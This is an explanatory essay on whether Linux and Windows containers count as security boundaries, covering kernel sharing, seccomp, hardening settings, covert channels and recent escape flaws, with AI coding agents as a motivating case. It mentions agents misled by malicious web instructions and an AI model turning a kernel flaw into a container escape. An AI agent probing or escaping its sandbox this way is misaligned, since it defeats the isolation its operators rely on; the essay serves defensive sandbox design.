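# Whether containers are a security boundary, and what counts as a proper sandbox short of an air gap

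## What containers, virtual machines and air gaps are, and what it means to call one a boundary

In computer security, a sandbox is an environment meant to limit what the code inside it can reach. Cloud companies use sandboxes to run many customers' programs on shared hardware, and analysts use them to study malware. Programmers have recently begun using them for AI coding agents, which install software and run commands with little supervision. The most common kinds are containers and virtual machines. Stricter sandboxes run the untrusted code on a dedicated computer, or on one with no network connection, an arrangement called an air gap.

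People broadly agree on how these barriers rank by strength. *Cloud Security* (2014), by the software security specialist David Wheeler, ranks air-gapped machines as the strongest, followed by separate machines on a network, virtual machines, containers and ordinary user accounts. The disagreement is over how strong a barrier must be to hold somebody who is trying to get out. That depends on the threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they can already do, and what needs protecting from them.

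### What stands between a program and a file

Suppose a computer, the host, holds a file of passwords, and its owner wants to run a program from an unverified source on the same machine. The program may contain malicious code, or it may be an AI agent misled by malicious instructions on a web page. Either way, it tries to read the file.

A running program is a process. On its own, a process can compute within its allotted memory and do little else. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, devices and the network, and the processor keeps ordinary processes out of the kernel's memory. To read a password file, for example, a process has to make a system call, a request to the kernel that names the file. The kernel checks the file's permissions against the account the process runs under, and returns either the contents or an error.

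If the owner started the program from their own account, the kernel returns the file's contents because it cannot check whether the owner intended the program to read them. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) notes that a coding agent running in an ordinary workstation account can access every file and open session that the account can. A separate account prevents this, provided that the file permissions are right, but the program can still attack the kernel. If an unusual system call can trigger a flaw in the kernel, the process may take control of the kernel and bypass the permission check. The attack surface is all the code and interfaces in which an attacker might look for such a flaw. It is large for an ordinary process because kernels handle file systems, networking and much else.

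A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the computer, usually with a separate file tree, process list and network. If a program in a container tries to open the host's password file, the kernel looks for it in the container's own file tree and doesn't find it. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017), in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, a bulletin from the US standards agency, write that each application "can only see and affect itself". They also say that the host should guard against "escape", in which code in the container gains access to something outside it that it was not meant to reach. These statements are compatible because the kernel that creates the restricted view also manages the disk holding the host's passwords, so a program that takes over the kernel can ignore the view. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*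 (2026), a design for running AI agents on clusters of containers, treats a single kernel vulnerability as enough for an escape. Sometimes a program can escape without one, because whoever set up the container gave it access to a folder on the host or to the service that manages containers.

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The program's system call goes to this kernel, which can access only a simulated disk that doesn't contain the passwords. If the program breaks the guest kernel, it gains full control of a computer that doesn't have the file. To get further, it has to break the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and, according to NIST, mediates their access to physical resources and isolates them from one another. A hypervisor offers far fewer services than a kernel, so there is less to attack. MITRE's *Containerization*,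 an entry in a catalogue of defences for embedded devices, gives this as the reason engineers generally consider containers the weaker form of isolation. But Wheeler points out that hypervisors and processors have vulnerabilities too, and that most hypervisor makers have put convenience and performance ahead of resistance to powerful attacks.

Virtual machines also take longer to start and use more memory than containers, so engineers have built compromises between the two. A microVM keeps the separate kernel but has very few simulated devices. A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is a program that handles a container's system calls itself, so few of them reach the real kernel.

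Moving the program to a second computer removes the shared kernel and the hypervisor. If a network joins the two machines, the program can still attack whatever services the first one offers, or log in if it has been given a credential that works there. Nagashima grants that a dedicated machine rules out guest-to-host escape, but adds that it does not restrict network actions or protect supplied credentials. An air gap also removes the network. No physical or automatic connection joins the system to any other, and data moves only when a person carries it across. The program's best remaining route to the passwords is through that person and the USB stick they carry.

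### Trust boundary, security boundary, hard barrier

In each of these settings, you can draw a line between the program and the file. People who argue over whether that line is "a boundary" are often making different claims about it.

The most modest claim is that the line is a trust boundary, which means only that code or data crosses it between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The term comes from threat modelling, the practice of diagramming a system to work out where someone could attack it. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* adds the trust boundary to the four standard symbols of a data flow diagram, and course notes from the University of Minnesota draw it as a dashed outline around parts that trust each other more than they trust anything outside. *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?*, from the practitioners' forum Threat Modeling Connect, discusses a 2024–2025 survey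 in which 72% of organisations used trust boundaries in their models and 64% of people defined one as a grouping of things that share a level of trust. These definitions don't specify how strong the boundary must be, so the same dashed outline could represent a user account or a locked room.

A security boundary is a separation that its maker promises will hold against an attacker, and the maker treats any breach as a security flaw to fix. Much of this usage comes from Microsoft. In *Malware Isolation and Security Boundaries*, Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich (2007) wrote that many Windows technologies that people saw as security boundaries were not, and that the company could not claim to have built a security sandbox unless it could guarantee that malware would not escape by following step-by-step instructions. His standard was strict partly because every Windows user would have Microsoft's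 sandbox, which would make it a worthwhile target, whereas a small firm's sandbox might survive because few malware authors would bother to attack it.

Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling, dislikes the distinction. In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, he resists the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. He would rather companies commit to every trust boundary they define and publicly abandon the ones that turn out to be no good. That might well be better practice, but designers would still need two terms, because they have to mark where trust changes before anyone knows whether the line can be defended.

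A container can therefore be a trust boundary without being a security boundary. Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel, are an example. An engineer would draw the same dashed line around one of them as around a Hyper-V virtual machine, but Microsoft lists Hyper-V virtual machines among its security boundaries and Windows Server Containers among its non-boundaries. Someone who found a way from the virtual machine to the password file could expect Microsoft to treat it as a breach of a promise, but Microsoft makes no such promise about the container's own isolation.

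The promise is about what the maker will do, so it can hold even if the boundary fails many times. Microsoft releases most of its security updates on a fixed day each month, which suggests that it expects some of its boundaries to break. Some people who ask whether a barrier is "real" want more than this promise. They want a hard barrier, where the defender has removed every path of attack and so has nothing to guard or repair.

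Hardness in this sense is easiest to establish for one path at a time. A second computer is a hard barrier against hypervisor flaws, because no hypervisor stands between the program and the file, but it does nothing to stop an attacker with a stolen password. It is doubtful that any barrier is hard against every path. Wheeler lists heat, fan speed and low-frequency magnetic radiation among the ways of getting data out of even air-gapped machines.

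### Lampson's confinement problem

A program often already has a user's data, because the user gave it the data to work on. The question is then whether the program can pass that data to somebody else. Butler Lampson gave this question its name in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer running someone else's service on a system that already prevents all unauthorised access. Wrong answers would be evidence that the service had done its job badly, but there would generally be no sign if it leaked the customer's data to its owner.

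Lampson listed the leaks he could think of and sorted the channels into three classes. Storage channels use anything that the service can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. The owner has to see the bill, and a service could encode up to a few tens of bits in the amount. Covert channels were never intended to carry information. For example, a service can switch between heavy computation and reading and writing files, and another program on the same machine can detect the effect on the system's speed. Such a channel is noisy, but a suitable code will get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

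These classes are not cleanly separated. One of Lampson's storage examples works without permission to write anything. On a system that prevents one program from reading a file while another is writing it, a program can make a file unavailable by opening it, and another program can test for that. An open file can then stand for one and a closed file for zero. If two programs are forbidden to communicate, one can still send the other a stream of any length by using one file for the data and two more as clocks, with which the sender marks each bit as ready and the receiver acknowledges it.

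The obvious remedy is what Lampson called total isolation, a rule that a confined program may not call any other program. He thought it "quite impractical" because it would forbid calls to the supervisor (roughly, what is now the kernel), and even the supervisor's ordinary scheduling of processor time can leak information. His alternative was to trust the supervisor and let the customer specify in advance everything the service sends through its legitimate and covert channels. The customer would work out the bill beforehand, as on a purchase order, and the supervisor would hold the program to a specified pattern of activity, slowing it down or generating spurious disk traffic where necessary. Lampson believed that a trustworthy supervisor was possible, but doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He acknowledged that enforcement might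 be expensive, and suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might just limit the capacity of the covert channels.

Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Wheeler took much the same view four decades later. A virtual machine with no network access can still signal to its neighbour by keeping the processor busy or leaving it idle, and he considers it impractical to write software that fully prevents this on a shared processor. A side channel is similar, but the attacker learns secrets from physical effects such as timing, without any help from the program that holds them.

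How much a slow leak matters depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes, while a gigabyte of customer records would take about 250 years. Capping the leak rate may therefore protect the records adequately without protecting the key at all.

### Stopping an attacker and limiting the damage

Lampson's two options, blocking every channel or tolerating a bounded leak, correspond to two aims for building barriers. One is hard isolation, which is meant to stop a determined attacker. Wheeler has in mind systems that a hostile state may target, or whose failure could kill many people or lose hundreds of millions of dollars. He argues that where any break would be a disaster, separation shouldn't rely on software, except possibly software that has been formally proved correct.

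The other aim is practical containment, which means limiting the harm from faults, accidents and lesser attacks with measures that people are willing to use. Nagashima's system for coding agents, for example, gives the agent full control of a virtual machine and accepts that an attacker who takes over that machine gets the project's code, its sessions and any credentials inside. The user keeps other projects elsewhere and can throw the machine away. Internet access stays on by default because agents need to download software. The host and the guest also share a clipboard, which can expose whatever the user last copied, but Nagashima judges the convenience worth the risk. These choices are reasonable for a small research group whose source code is not especially confidential and which may have no better practical option, though they would be serious mistakes for anyone guarding state secrets.

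AI agents make it harder to keep the two aims apart. An agent that was only making mistakes can start acting for an attacker after it reads a malicious instruction in a document. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) therefore treats the agent as the adversary whatever the cause of its behaviour, and assumes that it has every privilege inside the sandbox. Among the 68 coding-agent users in the paper's informal survey, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. The sample was small and came mostly from Prasakis's own circles, but it suggests that the practical alternative to a weak barrier is often no barrier.

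There are four views on what counts as a security boundary. The first is that a container doesn't, because it shares the host's kernel and one flaw in that kernel can undo the separation. Defenders of hardened containers answer that a container with few privileges and a short list of permitted system calls exposes so little of the kernel that it does count. Others, including Prasakis, want a separate kernel for any code that may turn hostile, so that an attacker who defeats the guest must still get through the hypervisor. The strictest view is that only physically separate machines are enough, since anything two programs share may fail or leak. Wheeler takes this view where a single break-in would be a disaster.

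## The case that a container is not a security boundary

Linux has no single feature called a container. Docker, the tool that made containers popular, creates one by starting an ordinary process and having the kernel apply several separate restrictions to it. The case against relying on containers for security concerns what those restrictions don't cover, so this section adds them one at a time.

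### Building a container from its parts

Suppose the untrusted program from the earlier example is running as an ordinary process and tries to read the host's password file. The first restriction is a set of namespaces, which control what the process can see. A kernel normally keeps one list of running processes, one set of network connections and one file tree for the whole computer. Namespaces divide these into separate instances, as Chandramouli explains in *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (2017), so a container can have its own root directory and its own list of attached disks. That separation hides the host's password file from the program.

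Containers share anything the kernel has not divided between them. Chandramouli gives hardware devices as an example, and Docker's documentation adds the system clock and the kernel keyring, where programs can store encryption keys and login credentials. The keyring caused problems early on because Linux kept a separate one for each user account, so containers running as root, the administrator account, shared a single keyring. Project Atomic's *Yet Another Reason Containers Don't Contain* (2014) describes a bug report about one container trying to use another's.

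Control groups limit how much processor time, memory and other resources a process may use, so that one container can't starve the rest. They don't hide anything, so containers can still use covert channels through the processor they share.

Traditionally, a process running as root could do anything. Linux now splits that power into around forty capabilities, and Docker gives a container only some of them. A program can therefore be root inside its container and still be unable to load new code into the kernel, set the clock or restart the machine. But capabilities don't restrict what an ordinary user may do, and an ordinary user can make most system calls.

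Seccomp, short for secure computing mode, filters system calls. The kernel checks each call against a list and returns an error if the call isn't allowed. Docker's default list blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls, which leaves roughly 260 or more. An older version allowed 311, according to ATO Pathways' *Docker Enterprise 2.x Linux/UNIX Security Technical Implementation Guide*. The two figures are hard to compare because the total varies with the kernel version and processor type, but in both cases a container can still make the great majority of calls.

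Counting calls also understates how much of the kernel remains exposed, because one call can lead to many parts of it. The socket call, for example, opens network connections but also gives access to the kernel's encryption code. Docker allows the call but blocks that use, a restriction it added because of a flaw that became known in 2026. The filter also has to be switched on. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, turned it off by default in 2018, according to anarc.at's *Updates in container isolation* (2018).

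The last part is a set of access rules, usually written for SELinux or AppArmor, which apply even to root. Google Cloud's *Why Container Security Matters to your Business* (2019) explains that they can, for instance, stop a container from writing to the special files that control the kernel's settings. If somebody mistakenly gave the container a folder on the host, a rule could still block access to the passwords in it. But the same kernel enforces these rules, so they depend on it working correctly.

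Some of the mechanisms that isolate a container overlap. Jessie Frazelle, who worked on Docker's default settings, points out in *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers* that the AppArmor rules, the seccomp list and the lack of a capability each stop a container from mounting a disk. An attacker who finds a gap in one still has to get past the other two.

### The shared-kernel argument

Overlapping checks work well against a program that asks for something it isn't allowed to have, but they are much less useful when the kernel mishandles a request that is allowed. In a 2018 talk reported by anarc.at, the Google engineer Tim Allclair gave the example of Dirty COW, a Linux flaw that an attacker could trigger through system calls permitted by containers' security profiles. Such an attack gets through the filter, and it may not need special capabilities either, since ordinary programs make the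 same calls. If it gives the attacker control of the kernel, the attacker can also bypass the namespaces and access rules.

Every container on a machine sends its system calls to the same kernel. sk counted about 43.2 million lines of code in a 2026 development version of the Linux kernel (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). Leemhuis reported that the code had passed 40 million lines after doubling in just under ten years (*Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*). Nobody expects so much code to be free of flaws, and an attacker needs only one that is reachable from inside a container. According to Red Hat's *Container Security*, the resulting damage extends to every running container and the host. If fifty customers run containers on one server, each therefore relies on the kernel for protection from the other forty-nine.

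Escaping a virtual machine takes more steps than escaping a container, as Daniel Walsh, a security engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, explained in *Are Docker containers really secure?* (2014). A program in a container can attack the host's kernel directly, but a program in a virtual machine must first break the guest kernel and the hypervisor, then get past SELinux rules.

### What Walsh, Google and Amazon concluded

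Walsh summed up his view as "Containers do not contain". He was responding to people who treated Docker as a safe way to run anything, including a colleague who told him that Docker was about running random code from the internet as root. He advised readers to treat root inside a container like root outside it, and to run only software from sources they already trusted. But he thought that someone who properly secured the services inside their containers, and didn't share the machine with other customers, was probably fine.

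Part of his case is out of date. He called incomplete namespaces the biggest problem, and listed disk devices and kernel modules (code that an administrator can add to a running kernel) among what Docker did not separate. A reader replied that Docker already kept containers away from those devices, and Docker's default filter now blocks the system calls that load modules or use the keyring. These measures address particular gaps in the namespaces, but the comparison with a virtual machine still holds because a program in a container still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel.

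Google's position is more qualified than Walsh's slogan. In *Exploring container security*, Allclair and Kaczorowski (2018) write that containers "were not designed to provide a strong security boundary", but they also call a container "one such security boundary, albeit not a very strong one". They use the term more loosely than Microsoft does, for any set of controls that enforces a trust boundary, so weak enforcement still counts. Like MITRE, they consider containers weaker than hypervisors because containers expose more to attack.

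Google aims to protect every trust boundary with at least two different security boundaries, both of which have to fail before an attacker gets across. A container supplies one of the two. In its 2019 white paper, Google Cloud treats a company's own reviewed code, working on public data, as a lower risk than code from an outside user or code that handles sensitive data. It suggests that an organisation might accept slower performance in return for more isolation in the riskier cases.

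The same white paper tells business readers that containers "are not a special security boundary", though it also accepts that a container can be considered a boundary with limitations. The introduction to gVisor, Google's user-space kernel, says "Containers are not a sandbox", then gives the narrower advice not to run potentially malicious code in a container without additional isolation. The quoted sentence is hard to take literally, since a container plainly limits what a program can reach.

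Google has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the additional isolation. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes a service that runs customers' containers inside gVisor or a microVM, and lists AI agents that write and run code without supervision as one reason to use it. However, Google says it also applies the two-boundary rule to its own systems.

In November 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded to three flaws in runc, a program that container tools use to start containers. It wrote in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to isolate customers from each other. AWS had evidently designed its service on the assumption that containers would fail, so it could tell customers that the flaws did not expose them to one another.

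Others argue that namespaces were never meant for security at all. Help Net Security's *Containers are just processes* calls the separation they create an illusion, and compares it to giving tenants keys to different rooms in a house where the internal doors all unlock from the inside. The claim about intent is doubtful, because the article itself traces the idea to web hosting companies in the 1990s that wanted to limit how far customers' scripts could reach into the host, which is a security purpose. A designer's intentions also don't determine whether a barrier holds. To argue that this one doesn't, the article relies on the shared kernel, as Walsh did.

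### Microsoft's servicing criteria

Microsoft has published a more exact version of the view because it has to decide which flaws in Windows get a security update. Its servicing criteria, first published in September 2018, define a security boundary as a logical division that keeps code and data in one domain apart from those in another that is more or less trusted. That definition alone would fit almost anything, including a container. But Microsoft also lists ten boundaries in Windows, with a security goal for each, and it doesn't consider a component a boundary unless it has explicitly named it as one.

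When somebody reports a flaw, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to meet the company's bar. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to provide a security update or guidance for supported versions, where commercially reasonable. Otherwise, by default it considers fixing the flaw in the next version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

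In January 2019 Microsoft added Windows Server Containers to its list of components that people commonly mistake for security boundaries. It explained that these containers isolate resources using a shared kernel and are not intended for hostile multi-tenancy, where parties who may attack one another run code on the same computer. It said customers should use Hyper-V isolated containers for that. These are Windows Server containers that each run inside a very small virtual machine, so an attacker who escapes from the container is still inside the virtual machine. Microsoft includes them in the virtual machine boundary on its list of security boundaries.

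Several of the boundaries on Microsoft's main list separate things that share a kernel, so sharing one does not by itself rule out a container. Processes on a Windows computer use the same kernel, as do user accounts and AppContainers, which Windows uses to confine individual applications. Microsoft intends to fix breaches of all three. The important difference is that a Windows Server Container can have an administrator inside it.

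In the same 2019 revision, Microsoft said that the separation between administrators and the kernel isn't a security boundary. It reasoned that administrators already control a computer's security, since they can disable security features and uninstall updates. That makes sense when the administrator is supposed to control the computer, but a customer who is the administrator of a container isn't supposed to control the host. The customer's processes still use the host's kernel, which Microsoft doesn't promise to defend against administrators. In its documentation on container security, Microsoft tells developers to assume that an administrator's process in a container can carry out any attack that it could on the host.

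If an application runs in a container under an unprivileged account, the normal Windows boundaries apply, so it should not be able to become an administrator or gain access to another user's resources. Windows provides two accounts for containers, ContainerAdministrator and ContainerUser, and Microsoft strongly recommends ContainerUser wherever several customers share a machine. If an operator allows containers to attach folders from the host, ContainerAdministrator could attach a folder of login keys and add its own key, which ContainerUser could not do.

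The distinction also affects how Microsoft handles escapes. The company says it is committed to patching every exploit that breaks the isolation of any type of Windows container. If an ordinary process breaches a security boundary, Microsoft investigates under its security criteria. But if an administrator's process escapes from a Windows Server Container, Microsoft classes the exploit as a non-security bug and patches it through normal servicing, with no commitment to release a security update.

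Using ContainerUser does not make the container what Microsoft calls a robust security boundary. The company says that, broadly, it does not consider the kernel a sufficient boundary for hostile multi-tenant workloads. Its main list of security boundaries nevertheless includes the one between ordinary processes and the kernel. The two positions are compatible if listing a boundary is a promise to repair it, not advice to rely on it alone. Microsoft can fix a hole in the kernel once it learns of it, but a cloud provider with hostile customers may be attacked before then.

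Microsoft makes the same judgement about Linux containers, but its opinion carries less weight there because it doesn't control Linux. Its advice to treat an administrator in a container as equivalent to one on the host is also too pessimistic for a typical Docker container, where root lacks many of its usual capabilities. But an ordinary user can trigger the flaws that matter most to the shared-kernel argument, so limiting root's capabilities doesn't protect against them.

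### How much a shared kernel proves

A shared kernel creates a path from one container to another, but the path may be hard to use. Few barriers would count as security boundaries if any path through them were enough to rule them out. Virtual machines on the same computer share a hypervisor, for example, and a suitable flaw in it could expose them all. In a 2019 account of gVisor's design, its developers assumed that an attacker with enough time and resources could compromise any security boundary, and they tried to make this require as much of both as possible. By that standard, the case against containers needs evidence that attackers can find and use kernel flaws easily enough to be a realistic threat.

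The size of the kernel is weak evidence that a container is not a security boundary. More than half of the code is drivers, according to Leemhuis, and any given server lacks the hardware for most of them. Neither the number of lines nor the number of system calls measures how much of the kernel a program in a container can exercise.

Not every escape needs a kernel flaw. iximiuz Labs, which publishes container training material, also lists operators' mistakes and flaws in the container runtime, the software that sets containers up. The runc flaws that AWS discussed were runtime flaws. These routes are good reasons for caution about containers in practice, but better software and more careful operators could in principle close them while the kernel remained shared.

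Recent kernel flaws are better evidence. In 2026 iximiuz Labs named five from the previous six to twelve months that could lead to a container escape. One of them prompted Docker to restrict the socket call. Red Hat's *A practical look at what happens when kernel bugs meet containers* tested that flaw and concluded that default controls probably weren't stopping it.

Such flaws also seem to have become easier to exploit. McCune (2026), in *Do containers still contain?*, writes that escapes used to take a skilled specialist time and effort to make, which limited how often attackers used them. But he had an AI model turn a newly published kernel flaw into a working escape, cheaply and within hours. He now thinks nobody should rely on a container for isolation if an attacker might be able to run code in it.

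McCune's test used a flaw that already had a patch, so his result applies more to machines that are behind on updates than to fully patched ones. But even a careful operator can fall behind for a while, because installing a new kernel usually means restarting the machine and every container on it.

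## The case that a hardened container is a boundary

People who defend containers usually accept that sharing a kernel makes containers weaker than virtual machines, but they argue that a weaker boundary is still a boundary. In *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers*, a white paper for the security firm NCC Group, Grattafiori (2016) accepts the usual ranking of containers below virtual machines and separate servers, but adds that "such security absolutes should offer little discouragement". Containers reduce what an attacker can reach and add little overhead, so he sees few good reasons to run a program with no isolation.

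On this view, strength comes in degrees, and "not a security boundary" mostly means "weaker than a virtual machine". MITRE, for example, follows its ranking by advising device designers to weigh risk against performance. The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker says that containers are not a security boundary, but Brooker (2023) explains that the remark is mostly about the tools that let programs share an operating system. "Container" also means a way of packaging and deploying software, which he considers a big win for security.

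Microsoft's definition of a boundary, which depends on a promise to fix flaws, doesn't clearly exclude Linux containers either. No single company makes that promise for them, because different groups maintain the kernel and the container tools. But Linux distributors do issue security fixes for kernel flaws that let an ordinary user become root, the flaws that worry container users most.

### Tightening a container

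People who defend containers as a security boundary mean hardened containers. The simplest way to harden one is to run its program as a non-root user, since Docker uses root by default.

The next step is to add a user namespace, which gives accounts different identities inside and outside the container. Root inside might be account 100,000 on the host, which has no special powers there. If the program gets hold of a host file belonging to the real root, the kernel allows it only the access that every user has, which may include reading the file. Rootless mode goes further and runs the container software itself under an ordinary account. *Towards Improving Container Security*, a 2021 study of nine escapes, found that each worked by exposing some component of the host inside the container, and proposed user namespaces as the defence.

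An operator can then remove capabilities. Many programs need none, but *BEACON* (2025), which presents a tool for generating tighter settings, reports that Docker leaves a container with 14 by default.

The seccomp list takes more thought. *Seccomp What Can It Do For You*, a talk by the Docker engineer Cormack, gives several reasons for blocking a system call. The call may have a long history of flaws, switch off a security feature, be obsolete, or affect something that has no namespace. Cormack lists user namespaces among the features with a history of flaws, although operators also use them as a defence. An operator creates a user namespace to confine a program, but a program that creates its own becomes root inside it and can then reach kernel code that is normally open only to administrators.

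The remaining steps keep parts of the host out of the container. The most dangerous part is the control socket, through which Docker receives commands. A program that can reach it can have Docker start a new container with the host's disk attached. NCC Group explains that some sockets are tied to the network rather than the file system, so a container that shares the host's network may be able to reach a control socket that isn't among its own files.

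Here is one configuration for Docker, with the kind of escape that each line closes:

| Setting | What it does | What it closes |
|---|---|---|
| `userns-remap` (for all of Docker) | Makes root inside an ordinary account outside | Using root's powers on a host file that has leaked in |
| `--user 1000:1000` | Starts the program without root | Attacks that need root inside the container |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes the remaining capabilities | Misuse of administrator powers, such as creating device files |
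| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Stops the program gaining rights by starting a more privileged one | Climbing back to root inside |
| `--security-opt seccomp=narrow.json` | Allows only the listed system calls | Kernel flaws behind all the other calls |
| `--read-only`, `--tmpfs /tmp` | Locks the container's files, with temporary space in memory | Planting an altered program for somebody else to run |
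| `--pids-limit 100` | Caps the number of processes | No escape, but it stops one container from swamping the host |
| No `--volume` for host folders | Keeps the host's files out | Reading or changing those files directly |
| No control socket, no `--network host` | Cuts the program off from Docker's controls | Ordering a new container with access to the host |
| No `--privileged` | Leaves the other protections on | Escapes that need no flaw at all |

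Most of these lines guard against operators' mistakes or remove privileges that the program never needed. The seccomp line does the most to reduce the program's exposure to kernel flaws.

### Frazelle's argument for several layers

Jessie Frazelle wrote *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers* after Google released gVisor in 2018, because she thought its publicity ignored the protection containers already had. She mainly argues that an attacker who finds a flaw in one layer still needs a flaw in the next. The layers overlap, so more than one of them blocks a program that tries to mount a disk, and they also fill each other's gaps. For instance, the limits on capabilities protect the system clock, which had no namespace. She claims only that containers are decently isolated by default, not that they are secure, since "literally nothing is secure".

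gVisor's developers had written that it can be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to define a reliable policy for arbitrary programs that nobody has seen before. Frazelle replied that she had done it. Before Docker turned on its default seccomp list, she tested the list against every Dockerfile (a recipe for building a container) on GitHub and collected the errors. Her work shows that one policy can suit almost every program. But it can do so only by allowing most of what any of them might ask for, which is why Docker's list blocks so few calls. A narrow list requires knowing the particular program, so the developers' objection still applies to code that nobody has seen.

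Aqua Security's *Container isolation* quotes Frazelle but draws the opposite conclusion, that the gaps between the layers show that containers are not security boundaries. Its example is that Kubernetes runs containers without seccomp by default. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to a container whose operator has turned seccomp on.

A more serious problem is that the layers can fail together. Suppose each of three layers stops nine attackers in ten. If they fail independently, only one attacker in a thousand gets past all three. But an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw like Dirty COW gets past all three at once. Frazelle's argument is therefore much weaker for flaws in the underlying kernel than for mistakes in one layer's rules.

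### Copy Fail as a test of the layers

Docker restricted the socket call because of a flaw known as Copy Fail, which researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026 and which had been in the Linux kernel since about 2017. The kernel keeps copies of recently read files in the page cache, an area of memory that the whole machine shares. The flaw let an ordinary program alter those copies even if it had no permission to change the files, so a read-only file tree gave no protection. The attack needed an unusual kind of socket, and Docker (2026) acknowledged that its default profiles had allowed containers to create one.

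Docker first blocked the socket with seccomp. But some 32-bit programs open sockets through an older system call whose arguments seccomp can't inspect, so Docker blocked that call altogether, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including game software. Its second fix restored the call and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, which check the request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. On systems running neither, programs can still open the socket through the older call.

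Docker concluded that the layers together "cover what neither can alone", which is Frazelle's argument. Docker also shipped its fixes before some distributors had patched their kernels, and for several days changing the container software was the only way to block the attack without rebuilding the kernel. However, Docker added the rules only after the flaw became public, so they could not have stopped anyone who found it earlier.

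User namespaces did better, because they didn't depend on anyone knowing about the flaw. *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on build machines for the GNOME desktop project, describes running the attack in a rootless container with seccomp switched off. The program became root inside the container, but it was still an ordinary user on the host and could not read the password file. The next day the engineer added that containers built from the same files share cached copies of them, so one container could alter a program that another then ran. An attacker would need to know which files the containers shared, which made this attack harder but not impossible.

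This success doesn't extend to every kernel flaw. The kernel keeps the record of which account is which in its own memory, so an attacker who can write to that memory can change the record.

### Bottomley's horizontal attack profile

James Bottomley, a Linux kernel developer then at IBM, complained in 2018 that people called hypervisors safer than containers without measuring anything. Bottomley (2018), in *Measuring the Horizontal Attack Profile of Nabla Containers*, proposed a measure. A horizontal attack is one in which a cloud customer breaks into the host or into another customer's workload. He estimated the risk as

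*horizontal attack profile ≈ d × L*

where *d* is the number of flaws per line of kernel code and *L* is the number of different lines of the host's kernel that a workload runs once it has settled into a routine. He assumed that *d* was the same throughout the kernel, so a workload that ran half as much kernel code carried half the risk. To estimate *L*, he traced which kernel functions the workload called and counted all the lines in each.

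Bottomley took measurements on a database and two web servers and found a much smaller security gap between containers and virtual machines than a count of interfaces had suggested. Containers looked ten times worse by that count because they could make around 300 system calls, while a virtual machine could make around 30 requests to its hypervisor. In his measurements, Docker was only marginally worse than Kata Containers, which puts containers inside virtual machines. gVisor was no better than Docker and sometimes worse. Nabla, a system built by IBM's own researchers, did best, and he rated it twice as secure as the hypervisor. He concluded that containers could be more secure than hypervisors, and that a Docker container with a well-crafted seccomp list was roughly as secure as one.

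Nabla differs a lot from an ordinary hardened container, though. Developers have to rebuild each program with a library that does much of a kernel's work, and seccomp then restricts the rebuilt program to the few system calls it still needs. Nabla's result is therefore better evidence for moving work out of the shared kernel than for tightening a normal container.

The measure also gives a strange result for programs with no isolation. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) counted the lines of kernel code run by four set-ups, including Amazon's Firecracker microVM, as they performed the same tasks.

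| Set-up | Lines of host kernel code run | System calls allowed, of about 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 63,163 | No special limit |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 36 |
| Linux container | 90,595 | All except 44 |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 53 |

The ordinary process has the lowest count because isolation adds work for the kernel. By Bottomley's measure it would be the safest of the four, although it has no added isolation. gVisor and the container run almost the same amount of code, but a program that took over gVisor's user-space kernel could attack the host kernel through only 53 system calls, compared with roughly 300 for a program in the container.

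The kernel code an application normally uses is a poor guide to what an attacker can reach, because attackers don't have to behave normally. *Quantifiable Run-time Kernel Attack Surface Reduction* (Kurmus, Dechand and Kapitza, 2014) found that handling a typical network service's system calls left up to 90% of the kernel's functions unused. Copy Fail was in a part of the kernel that most applications don't use, according to Feistel Party's *Deny alg_socket to Containers with SELinux to Mitigate CVE‑2026‑31431* (2026), so a trace of a normal web server would probably have missed it. Bottomley acknowledged that a malicious program could "explode this result" by making calls that the application doesn't normally use.

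His assumption about flaws is doubtful too. In *Lock-in-Pop*, Li, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues (2017) recorded which kernel code popular programs used and compared it with the locations of 40 serious flaws. The popular code made up 12.4% of the kernel, so an even spread would have put about five of the flaws there, but it contained only one. They attribute this to constant use, which exposes bugs that developers then fix.

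This counts against Bottomley's measure but in favour of hardening. If flaws are concentrated in code that few programs use, an operator can remove a good deal of risk by blocking features the program doesn't need. The amount of code the program normally runs then becomes a better measure of the danger, because the filter keeps an attacker closer to the program's normal behaviour. The measure is still rough, since a permitted system call can reach rarely used code.

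### How many attacks hardening stops

The same team tried to trigger 35 kernel flaws from inside several kinds of container. *Lock-in-Pop Design* reports that they triggered 8 in Docker, 12 in LXC, an older container system, and only one in their own prototype, which restricted programs to the commonly used parts of the kernel.

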